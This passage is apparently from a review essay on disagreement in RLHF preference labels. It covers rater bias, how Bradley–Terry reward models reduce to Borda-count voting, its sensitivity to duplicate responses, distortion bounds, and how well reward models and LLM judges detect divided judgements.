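Repeating a question is less informative if the same temporary influence affects both answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that strain at work could be such an influence. Raters who have spent hours reading about abuse or self-harm might, for example, start to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional reassurance.

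Such effects average out in a large dataset if they vary at random between raters and over time, but not if they push in one direction. Suppose a fifth of all labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the reassuring response. That response's share of the votes rises by 0.2 × 0.15, or three percentage points, however many labels the developer collects. A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the gap between the two responses' scores. With the penalty β at 0.1, tuning would multiply the odds of the reassuring response by about 3.3.

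These numbers are illustrations. The paper has no data on raters and offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a design for an audit. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it acknowledges that direct evidence about people who rank responses is limited. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, and measure how reassuring the answers are. The paper also acknowledges that this could show that the measurements work but not that raters' states caused any difference. To test whether the preference for reassurance grows with exposure to disturbing material, researchers would need records that only the companies hold.

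The hypothesis still matters for telling norms from noise. Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same shifts and with the same material, could agree with one another and disagree with everyone else, much as people with a shared norm would. Recruiting more such raters would help less than it seems. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Repeat questions would be more useful if they were asked on a different day, or at the start of a shift if the rater first answered at the end of one.

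### Did they answer the same question?

A rater can give the same answers every time and still disagree with others for reasons unrelated to norms. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Repeat tests can't detect this difference because each rater's answers stay the same.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, their ratings never changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The differences between raters seem to have been stable, but they were presumably about what counts as similar rather than about any moral standard.

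Researchers can ask raters for their reasons to find out what question they were answering. This method has been best tested on a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), raters' explanations showed that they often chose different labels because they were answering different questions about the same text. On about 13% of items, raters who chose the same label had understood the text differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports that two raters who used the same type of reasoning were very likely to choose the same label.

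Raters' reasons can also show that they agree less about fairness than their votes suggest. Lerner and colleagues learned only from raters' explanations that some votes for equal treatment came from people who opposed all moderation.

People sometimes invent reasons after the fact, so it helps to check a stated reason against answers to related items. Suppose the rater who chose response B says that the question about Muslims is threatening because Muslims in that town face hostility. We could then ask about a town where Lutherans are the persecuted minority and Muslims are secure. A rater who is applying a norm of protecting vulnerable groups should reverse their answer and accept deleting only the comment about Lutherans. A rater with a norm of equal treatment should object in both towns. If we checked only whether raters treated the two religions alike, the first rater would seem inconsistent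 even though they had applied the same norm in both towns.

It also helps to clarify the item and ask the raters again. They might have assumed different things about where the comments appeared, or whether the moderator could delete both. If they agree after the clarification, the disagreement came from the unclear question. If they still disagree once everyone has the same facts, and their reasons appeal to different standards, a conflict of norms is much more likely.

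### What if both responses are acceptable?

Raters who have stable views and understand the question the same way can still give different answers without being in conflict. For example, two people who find both responses acceptable may choose different ones if they can pick only one. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

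Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested how often people accept more than one response. They took topics such as religion, language and workplace rules from Malaysian online discussions, and used language models to write prompts and three responses to each. They randomly assigned each of the 107 prompts to three of 20 Malaysian participants, who marked every response as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. Participants could accept any number of the three responses, including none.

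For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, for example, all three judges accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A rule that keeps only the most popular response would discard the second response.

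The 79% figure follows from participants' general willingness to accept responses, and doesn't show that particular responses appealed to particular cultural perspectives. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgement were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. When the researchers required all three judges to accept a response, the share of prompts with several acceptable responses fell to 21.5%, compared with about 18% under the same assumption of independence.

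The study also did not include a group who had to choose only one response. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice always produces a winner and so can make people appear to agree. By the same logic, it can make them appear to conflict, because judges who all accept both A and B have to choose between them on some minor point and may split. That is a reasonable inference from the data, but the study did not test it. An experiment could assign some people to choose one response and others to accept as many as they liked, then count how many of the splits involved a response that someone actually rejected.

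Raters can accept the same response while holding different norms. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Supporters of these opposed fairness norms might all accept a chatbot response that explains both positions, but disagree completely about one that recommends a policy. Whether a conflict of norms shows up in the labels therefore depends partly on which responses raters see.

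### Two votes to one

At least six explanations fit the vote on the moderator's question, and most splits will involve some mixture of them.

| Explanation | If the same raters answer again | Other evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| One rater made a mistake | That rater switches after a careful look | Pointing out the mistake ends the disagreement |
| All three lean weakly towards A | Any of them may switch | They call the difference between the responses slight |
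| One rater was tired or upset | That rater switches on another day | Other answers drift over the same shift |
| They understood the question differently | They repeat their answers | Agreement follows once the question is clearer |
| They find both responses acceptable | They may switch | They accept both when they have the option |
| They hold conflicting norms | They repeat their answers, even after clarification | They reject the other response, and their reasons predict their answers to related items |

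Asking the same raters to label an item again quickly separates some of these explanations. If all three raters lean towards A and each chooses it 80% of the time, the chance that the same dissenter picks B again while the other two pick A is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 13%. The chance that this happens in two further rounds is below 2%. Raters with settled views would repeat the pattern every time, whether they disagree about norms or about what the question means.

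Adding raters gives a better estimate of how large the minority is. A panel of three gives a poor one, because it will split two to one in favour of A 24% of the time if nine in ten people in the pool prefer A, and 38% of the time if the pool is evenly divided. But if each rater answers only once, even with 1,000 raters we could not tell whether the dissenters hold firm views or the whole pool wavers.

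Repeat labels need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label task, at 50 cents per label, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats would identify erratic raters, but a random 5% would miss most of the comparisons on which raters had split. To learn why three people disagreed over the comments about Muslims and Lutherans, a developer would have to ask them about that comparison again and read their reasons.

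## What voting rule does a reward model apply to conflicting labels?

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses to the moderator's question about the comments on Muslims and Lutherans. Sixty choose response A, which advises equal treatment, and 40 choose response B, which lets the moderator delete only the comment about Muslims. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the penalty β at 0.1, tuning multiplies that gap by ten, so the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model gave the two responses equally often, the tuned model would give A about 98% of the time.

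A 60–40 split in labels could come from two firm camps, with 60 raters for A and 40 against it, or from 100 hesitant raters who each choose A 60% of the time. The tuned model is the same in both cases. In the divided group, 40 people almost always get advice they reject, while in the hesitant group nobody minds much either way.

With two responses, a reward model applies simple majority rule, because the response with more than half of the labels gets the higher score. With three or more, reasonable voting rules can pick different winners. A developer who fits a reward model uses one of these rules, usually without deciding to.

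### Three responses and the Borda count

Suppose the moderator now asks for a general policy on comments that differ only in the group they mention. The raters see three answers:

- A: treat the comments identically.
- B: treat them differently by default, to protect the more vulnerable group.
- C: treat them identically, with exceptions where one group is at a disadvantage.

Of 100 raters, 55 rank the answers A, C, B and 45 rank them C, B, A (the numbers are again invented). The table gives the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

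| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 0% | 0.225 |
| C | 45% | 100% | – | 0.725 |

The last column shows each answer's average chance of beating another answer. Ranking answers by this average is called the Borda count. C wins the Borda count, but A is the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the other answers.

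A Bradley–Terry fit also puts C first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved for RLHF that, in an idealised setting, such a fit always ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

The theorem concerns a single prompt and needs four conditions. There must be unlimited comparisons, and both responses in each comparison must come from independent draws from the same distribution. The reward model must be free to give each response any score, regardless of the scores of the others. Finally, the loss must have a minimum at finite scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee by adding a small penalty on large scores. The proof without that penalty takes three steps:

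1. Change the score r(y) of one response and leave the others alone. The slope of the loss is proportional to the average, over the opponents z that y faces, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) minus the share of raters who prefer y to z. In other words, it is the predicted win rate minus the actual win rate.
2. At the minimum, the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. The actual average is the Borda score, which gives Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).
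3. Define f(t) as the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). All responses face the same opponents (if we count a response's comparison with itself as a tie), so the same f applies to each of them, and Borda(y) = f(r(y)). Since σ rises as its input rises, so does f. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and the reverse.

In the example, the fitted scores are about 0 for A, −0.99 for B and 0.53 for C. The model matches each answer's average win rate, but its prediction for each contest is off by 18 percentage points. It predicts that 63% of raters prefer C to A, when only 45% do. One number per answer cannot reproduce all three contests, so the fit spreads the error among them. Tuning with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of producing C rather than A by about 200.

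C may not be the wrong answer, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 45 rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable options, and note the usual criticism that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. A developer who wants a compromise between two fairness norms might choose C deliberately. But a developer who reads the scores as a record of what most raters prefer will be mistaken about A and C.

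Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If 36 of the 55 raters who favour A pretended to prefer B to C, C's Borda score would fall to 0.545 and A would win. A paid rater who sees one comparison at a time and doesn't know how others voted is unlikely to try this, but an organised group giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

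### Majority vote can change the winner

Taking a majority vote before training turns the 55% shares in the table into 100% and the 45% shares into 0%. Each answer's Borda score then becomes the share of contests it wins, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B. Halpern and colleagues note that developers who take majority votes before training are applying the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. With the same 100 people, keeping every label produces a chatbot that recommends exceptions for disadvantage, while taking majority votes produces one that recommends identical treatment.

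This result depends on having enough raters to find the true majority. If a fresh panel of three labels each comparison, A beats C in only 57% of the votes, and C still has the higher Borda score (0.71 against 0.57). A would overtake C only with about 19 raters per panel. Developers who collect three to five labels per comparison are therefore using a rule between the two, which is nearer to the Borda count on closely divided questions.

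Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, even if every rater has a consistent ranking. No answer then beats all the others, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't match all three majorities. Some other voting rules, such as maximal lotteries, choose among the answers at random.

### The choice of responses affects the result

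In the example, A would have beaten C by 55 to 45 if the raters had seen only those two. Adding B makes C the winner, even though nobody ranks B first, because C beats B by a much wider margin than A does.

A's win rate is five percentage points higher than C's against opponents of type A or C, but 45 points lower against B. If B makes up a share w of the sampled responses, A's overall win rate is higher than C's only when 0.05 × (1 − w) is greater than 0.45 × w, which means that w must be below 10%.

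Near-duplicates can push B over that threshold. Suppose a set of 20 responses has 19 versions of A or C and one version of B, and raters are indifferent between versions of the same answer. B's share is 5%, so A wins. Adding two paraphrases of B raises its share to 14%, so C wins, even though no rater has changed their mind and the paraphrases express no new position.

Such clusters are common because a language model that answers the same prompt many times often repeats a few answers in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who proved in 2025 that a weighted version of the Bradley–Terry loss is stable when near-duplicates are added to the data. The loss weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases of B would then share roughly the weight that a single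 version had.

Someone still has to decide when two responses are close. The proof also requires raters' preferences to change gradually as responses become less alike, which may not be true of normative disagreements. For example, A and C could differ only in a final sentence about exceptions that divides the raters.

DPO has the same problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, the higher a response's Borda score, the larger the factor by which DPO multiplies its probability under the starting model. In one of the paper's examples, two equally large groups have different favourites among three responses. When the third response rises from 2% to 4% of the sampled responses, DPO switches which of the two favourites it ranks higher.

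They then looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, they estimated how much different political groups valued each answer and calculated the Borda ranking under different sampling distributions. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer for 136. In half of the cases where it changed, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, the Borda count with uniform sampling put "not too likely" first, although every political group ranked it second or third.

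These calculations used estimated values and simulated comparisons because the survey's respondents had not been asked to compare pairs of answers. The results suggest that sensitivity to sampling is fairly common when groups differ as they do in opinion polls, but do not show how often this sensitivity changes a trained chatbot's behaviour.

### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

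If every rater prefers response A to response B, the Borda count ranks A higher. Any rater who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to that response, so A's win rate can't be lower than B's. But the Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it calculates all scores from shared parameters, and a change that makes one score more accurate can make another less accurate.

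*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that restricting a reward model to a linear form can make it reverse a preference that every rater shares. A linear reward model scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. It resembles a language model with fixed internal representations and a single trainable layer on top.

This example adapts their proof. Suppose responses differ only in how strictly they insist on equal treatment and how clearly they explain themselves. Sixty raters like strictness and care four times as much about clarity. The other 40 dislike strictness and are indifferent to clarity.

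| Response | Strictness | Clarity | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers response 6 to response 5. The 60 like it because it is slightly clearer, and the 40 because it is slightly less strict. If every rater compares every pair and always chooses the response they value more, the best fit gives strictness a weight of about 0.22 and clarity about 0.09. With these weights, response 6 scores below response 5.

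This happens because the same two weights have to fit all 15 pairs of responses. In twelve of those pairs, the responses differ a lot in strictness or clarity, so those pairs largely determine the weights. Responses 5 and 6 differ so little that changing the weights to order them correctly would worsen the fit on other pairs.

Ge and colleagues proved the result for a wide class of loss functions that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. They also showed that any linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They found a linear rule that avoids this. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear model can rank there without reversing a unanimous preference. The guarantee requires each rater's own ranking to fit a linear model.

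More flexible reward models can fail too. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to scores that are polynomials of limited degree in the features. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that the fitted model does respect unanimous preferences when the data is evenly spread, meaning that comparisons cover all directions of difference between responses equally. Even with such data, the model can contradict a consistent majority ranking that it could represent.

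Nasipuri and colleagues fix a value in the original proof, which leaves the theorem intact. They also look for the smallest set of adjustments to individual responses' scores that would make a linear model respect unanimous and majority preferences. Adjustments calculated for responses in the dataset can't be applied to new ones, so for practical use they propose a method that also reduces the errors the linear model makes without adjustments. On a dataset with labels from individual raters, this method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by only about 16% compared with an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

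It is unclear how much this matters for the reward models companies use. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, since developers often train the internal representations along with the final layer. The reversal in the example is also small. With β at 0.1, tuning on a gap of 0.02 would multiply the odds of response 5 over response 6 by only about 1.2. The proofs show that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen or how large they are.

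Few preference datasets could reveal such a reversal. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) adapts the unanimity requirement to raters who each compare only some pairs by applying it only to pairs that every rater has compared. When a developer collects one label per comparison from a large pool of raters, no pair meets that condition.

### What preference labels leave out

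How strongly a rater prefers a response can matter, as well as which response they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but the minority who qualify may need that information to afford college.

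Suppose 80% of users lose one point of value when a response mentions the grant, and the other 20%, low-income students, gain ten. Mentioning it raises the average by 1.2 points, yet 80% of labels favor leaving it out. With β at 0.1, tuning would multiply the odds of leaving it out by about a million. If the low-income students gained only two points, leaving the grant out would be better on average, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons, however many there are, can always rank responses by their average value.

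Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weaker a rater's preference, the more often they choose the other response, so repeated choices provide some information about intensity. But the logistic function flattens out, which makes strong preferences hard to tell apart. A rater who values A three points above B will choose A 95% of the time, and doubling the difference to six points raises this only to 99.8%.

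The original 60–40 split has another possible explanation. If 82% of raters value A one point above B, and 18% value B six points above A, the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second almost never does. A then gets 60% of the labels even though B's average value is about a quarter of a point higher. The reward model would be identical to one fitted to 100 raters who all lean slightly towards A.

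Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order does match the order of average value when raters' deviations from the average are random, independent and follow the same distribution for every response (with a mild condition on that distribution). Carelessness and passing moods might produce deviations close to this, but a conflict of norms does not, because people who value identical treatment less than average will predictably value exceptions more. The standard method is therefore easier to justify when disagreement is noise than when it reflects conflicting norms.

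Researchers disagree about whether intensity should count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whichever group has the most extreme preferences. Shirali and colleagues defend averaging because labels can't show where anyone's scale begins. If one group of raters valued every response five points more, their choices would stay the same. A rule that helps whoever is worst off depends on those starting points, but choosing the response with the highest average doesn't, because the extra points raise every response equally. The same is true of a weighted average, and Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

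### Two comparisons from the same rater

A developer can recover some of the missing information by collecting more than one label from each person. Repeating a question, for example, helps to distinguish groups that firmly disagree from raters who are unsure.

Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much raters differ. They take the chance that a rater chooses A both times and subtract the square of the overall share for A. If 60 of 100 raters always choose A and the other 40 always choose B, the result is 0.6 − 0.36, or 0.24. If all 100 raters instead choose A with probability 0.6, independently each time, it is 0.36 − 0.36, or zero. They use this figure to calculate the variance in how much people prefer A to B, then correct the DPO loss with it so that the tuned policy comes closer to the one with the highest average value. The correction is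 approximate and works less well when preferences vary widely.

A rater's two labels can concern different pairs of responses. If people who choose equal treatment for Muslims and Lutherans also tend to choose it for men and women, that correlation suggests distinct camps. A population of equally hesitant people would not show it. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences if each rater's values fit a linear model and some further conditions hold. They also mention response times as a possible clue to how strongly raters hold their preferences.

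To test how decided raters are by showing them the same comparison twice, a developer has to record which labels came from the same person, though not who that person is. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it out of habit will look more decided than they are.

### How much value can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses distortion to measure how far a developer might end up from the best possible result when labels do not reveal average value. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the policy that the alignment method produces. A distortion of 3 means that raters may get only a third of the value they could have had.

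They assume that each rater values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses y over z with probability σ(s × (value of y − value of z)). The number s measures how sharply raters' choices follow their values. (The paper calls it β, which here stands for the penalty in tuning.) If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

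(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

The paper proves that the Borda count's distortion can't exceed the square of this number when there is no penalty for leaving the starting model. The table gives both limits for several values of s.

| s | How often a rater chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
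| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Hesitant raters' choices carry more information about how strongly they value a response than decisive raters' choices do. When raters are hesitant (small s), the share who choose a response rises almost in proportion to how much they value it, so counting votes comes close to adding up values. When they are decisive (large s), mild and strong preferences produce nearly the same label.

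An example based on their proof shows why no method can do better. Suppose s is 5 and a fifth of raters value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value it at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also split evenly against one another, so every pair looks tied, even though the special response has an average value of 0.20 and each of the others only 0.08. A method that sees one label per rater can do no better than guess which response is special.

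When s is large, the Borda count's worst case is at least about s, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy directly on head-to-head win rates, reaches that minimum.

RLHF does worse when the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which distortion grows exponentially with s. For example, a popular response may appear in nearly all comparisons even though the starting model almost never gives it. A second response has some value to most people, and a third has value only to a tiny minority. Both usually lose to the popular response, so their scores depend on how often they beat it. The minority's firm votes for the third can produce more wins than the majority's weaker support for the second, which gives the third the higher score. The penalty keeps the tuned policy from moving to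 the popular response, so it chooses the third, which has no value to anyone outside the minority.

If the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any fixed s. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because the leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

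These results are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data, and they assume that one person's value of 1 equals another's. They do not estimate the loss in any real system, and nobody has established the value of s for paid raters judging questions of fairness. The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the starting model generates the responses that raters compare.

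## Can a reward model tell divided judgements from agreed ones?

A developer who knew which comparisons divide people could remove them from training, pay for more labels on them, or write a rule for how the chatbot should handle such cases. Collecting several labels for every comparison is expensive, so it would help if the reward model could predict where people disagree.

The obvious thing to check is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters should split almost evenly when the gap is small, and nearly all should agree when it is large. This makes sense if people disagree mainly because two responses are about equally good.

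Gooding and Mansoor (2023) took that view of disagreement in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used an OpenAI dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. Raters split 11 to 11 over two similar summaries of a question about a road trip, but voted 22 to 0 for the clearer summary of a post about dating a married man.

They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture and a random sample. The mixture produced the most accurate model and the lowest-agreement set the least accurate, so some contested comparisons were worth keeping. However, the model trained on the mixture followed experts' ratings of relevance more closely than the model trained on the highest-agreement set (a rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.51), but followed their ratings of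 factual consistency less closely (0.35 against 0.75).

Two summaries of the same post differ much less than a refusal and a full answer do. Raters with different norms can split evenly over two responses even when each side thinks one is much better. To find out whether score gaps reveal such splits, researchers need comparisons labelled by several people, with every label kept.

### What divides raters

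Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, marking a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores, treating a one-point difference as slight and a larger one as significant.

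A pair counted as divided if raters preferred different responses, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The figures are not directly comparable, partly because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who dissents. If one person in ten prefers the less popular response, a panel of four will split 34% of the time and a panel of three 27%.

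The table shows how common the researchers' ten causes of disagreement were in samples of divided pairs. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How to read an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
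| How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement concerned length, format or unclear requests. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Raters disagreed about which response was better, and people with the same moral standards could disagree about that.

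Norms are most likely to matter in the four rows about refusals, which are a smaller part of the total and almost absent from HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, one user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can be both privileged and oppressed, and the other rejected the premise. A rater's preference between those answers could easily depend on their view of fairness.

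The difference between the datasets probably comes from their prompts, since MultiPref includes some from an Anthropic collection built around harmful requests. A developer who collects labels mostly on everyday requests will find few disagreements over norms, but that isn't evidence that users agree about contested questions.

The percentages come from small samples, and sorting the pairs into categories took judgement. When three of the researchers independently categorised 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The categories also describe how the responses differ, which may not be why a rater preferred one. Someone who prefers the shorter answer may like brevity, or may object to a lecture in the longer one.

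### How strongly reward models take sides

Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained one on majority labels and the other on every rater's label. For each test pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to whichever response it scored higher, which is always at least 50%. A model that matched the votes exactly would give 100% to unanimous pairs and, with four raters, at most 75% to divided ones.

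| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better response | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most raters see a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Raters are divided | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Raters are divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

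Training on all the labels made the models less confident about everything. On MultiPref, they were almost as confident about divided pairs (66.3%) as about agreed ones (66.9%). On HelpSteer2, they were three or four percentage points less confident about divided pairs.

Both versions were clearly less confident when most raters saw a tie. The gap therefore contains some information about whether two responses are equally good, but very little about whether raters are divided. On MultiPref, the models were most confident when raters had strong, opposing preferences. One likely reason is that sharply different responses give raters more to disagree about and are easier for the model to tell apart.

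The researchers measured detection directly with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each method gives every pair of responses a number for predicted disagreement among raters. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher number than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Perfect detection scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For models that give each response a single score, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two scores as a prediction of more disagreement.

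All of these models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. They included two larger public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), both tested on MultiPref. Each test set contained only about 70 strongly divided pairs, so the margin of error is about 0.08 by a standard approximation. Most of the scores are therefore consistent with guessing.

Nemotron's score of 0.40 suggests that its gaps were larger on divided pairs. Reversing the rule, so that a large gap predicts division, would raise the score to 0.60. The reversed rule would still be unreliable, because the single-score models scored 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2, where reversal would gain almost nothing.

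Even a perfect model could not score 1 on these tests. If a fifth of people would choose the less popular response, four raters will still all pick the more popular one 41% of the time, and the test will count the pair as agreed.

A smaller study found that scores partly follow public opinion, but less closely where several answers are acceptable. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how ten others would vote on each of 150 pairs. The reward model's predictions correlated with the estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. However, people's guesses about others' preferences can show much less disagreement than their own answers.

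Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to teach a reward model which pairs were contested without paying for more labels. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and changed the loss to:

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

The margin m is 0 if the language model's ten verdicts split five to five and 1 if they are unanimous. A larger margin trains the reward model to put the two scores further apart, so it learns to separate them more when the verdicts are unanimous. The correlation for prompts with several acceptable answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63. But ten verdicts from one language model show how much that model's judgements vary, which may have little to do with how ten people would divide.

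### Do language models used as judges do better?

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two responses is better, especially in benchmarks, where human raters would be slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge with the instructions from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs that raters agreed on and 73.8% of the pairs that divided them. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner for 64.6% of agreed pairs, 57.3% of divided pairs and 65.0% of pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

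The judge can be right to name a winner, since three of the four raters may have preferred that response. But consistently favouring one side of a dispute is a problem, because developers will then tune their models towards that side. On divided MultiPref pairs with prompts from the Anthropic collection, the judge chose a response that complied with the request over a refusal 68% of the time, and chose the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses were refusals, it chose the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help in 77% of cases, and in 71% it rejected the one that plainly stated an inability to comply.

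When a request was unclear, the judge also gave higher scores to answers that covered several possible meanings (an average of 8.5 out of 10) than to clarifying questions (6.9). A developer could reasonably choose either approach, but the second would score lower on the benchmark.

Language models acting as judges can agree on how two responses differ but disagree on which is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models choose between responses in 50,013 pairs and separately compare them on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and harmfulness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, excluding two judges strongly influenced by response order. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific.

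This suggests that the judges notice much the same qualities but weigh them differently. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 cases chosen because the models had disagreed about them. Pairs of raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on individual attributes 92.8% of the time. Such disagreement can reflect a conflict of norms, as when two people agree that a response is both more informative and more harmful but disagree about which quality should decide the winner. It can also arise when people weigh detail against brevity, which need not involve a norm.

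The reported figures also somewhat overstate the agreement between models. Cao and colleagues counted an attribute comparison only if each judge gave the same answer after the responses swapped places, which removes many uncertain judgements. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, so some of their disagreements were about facts.

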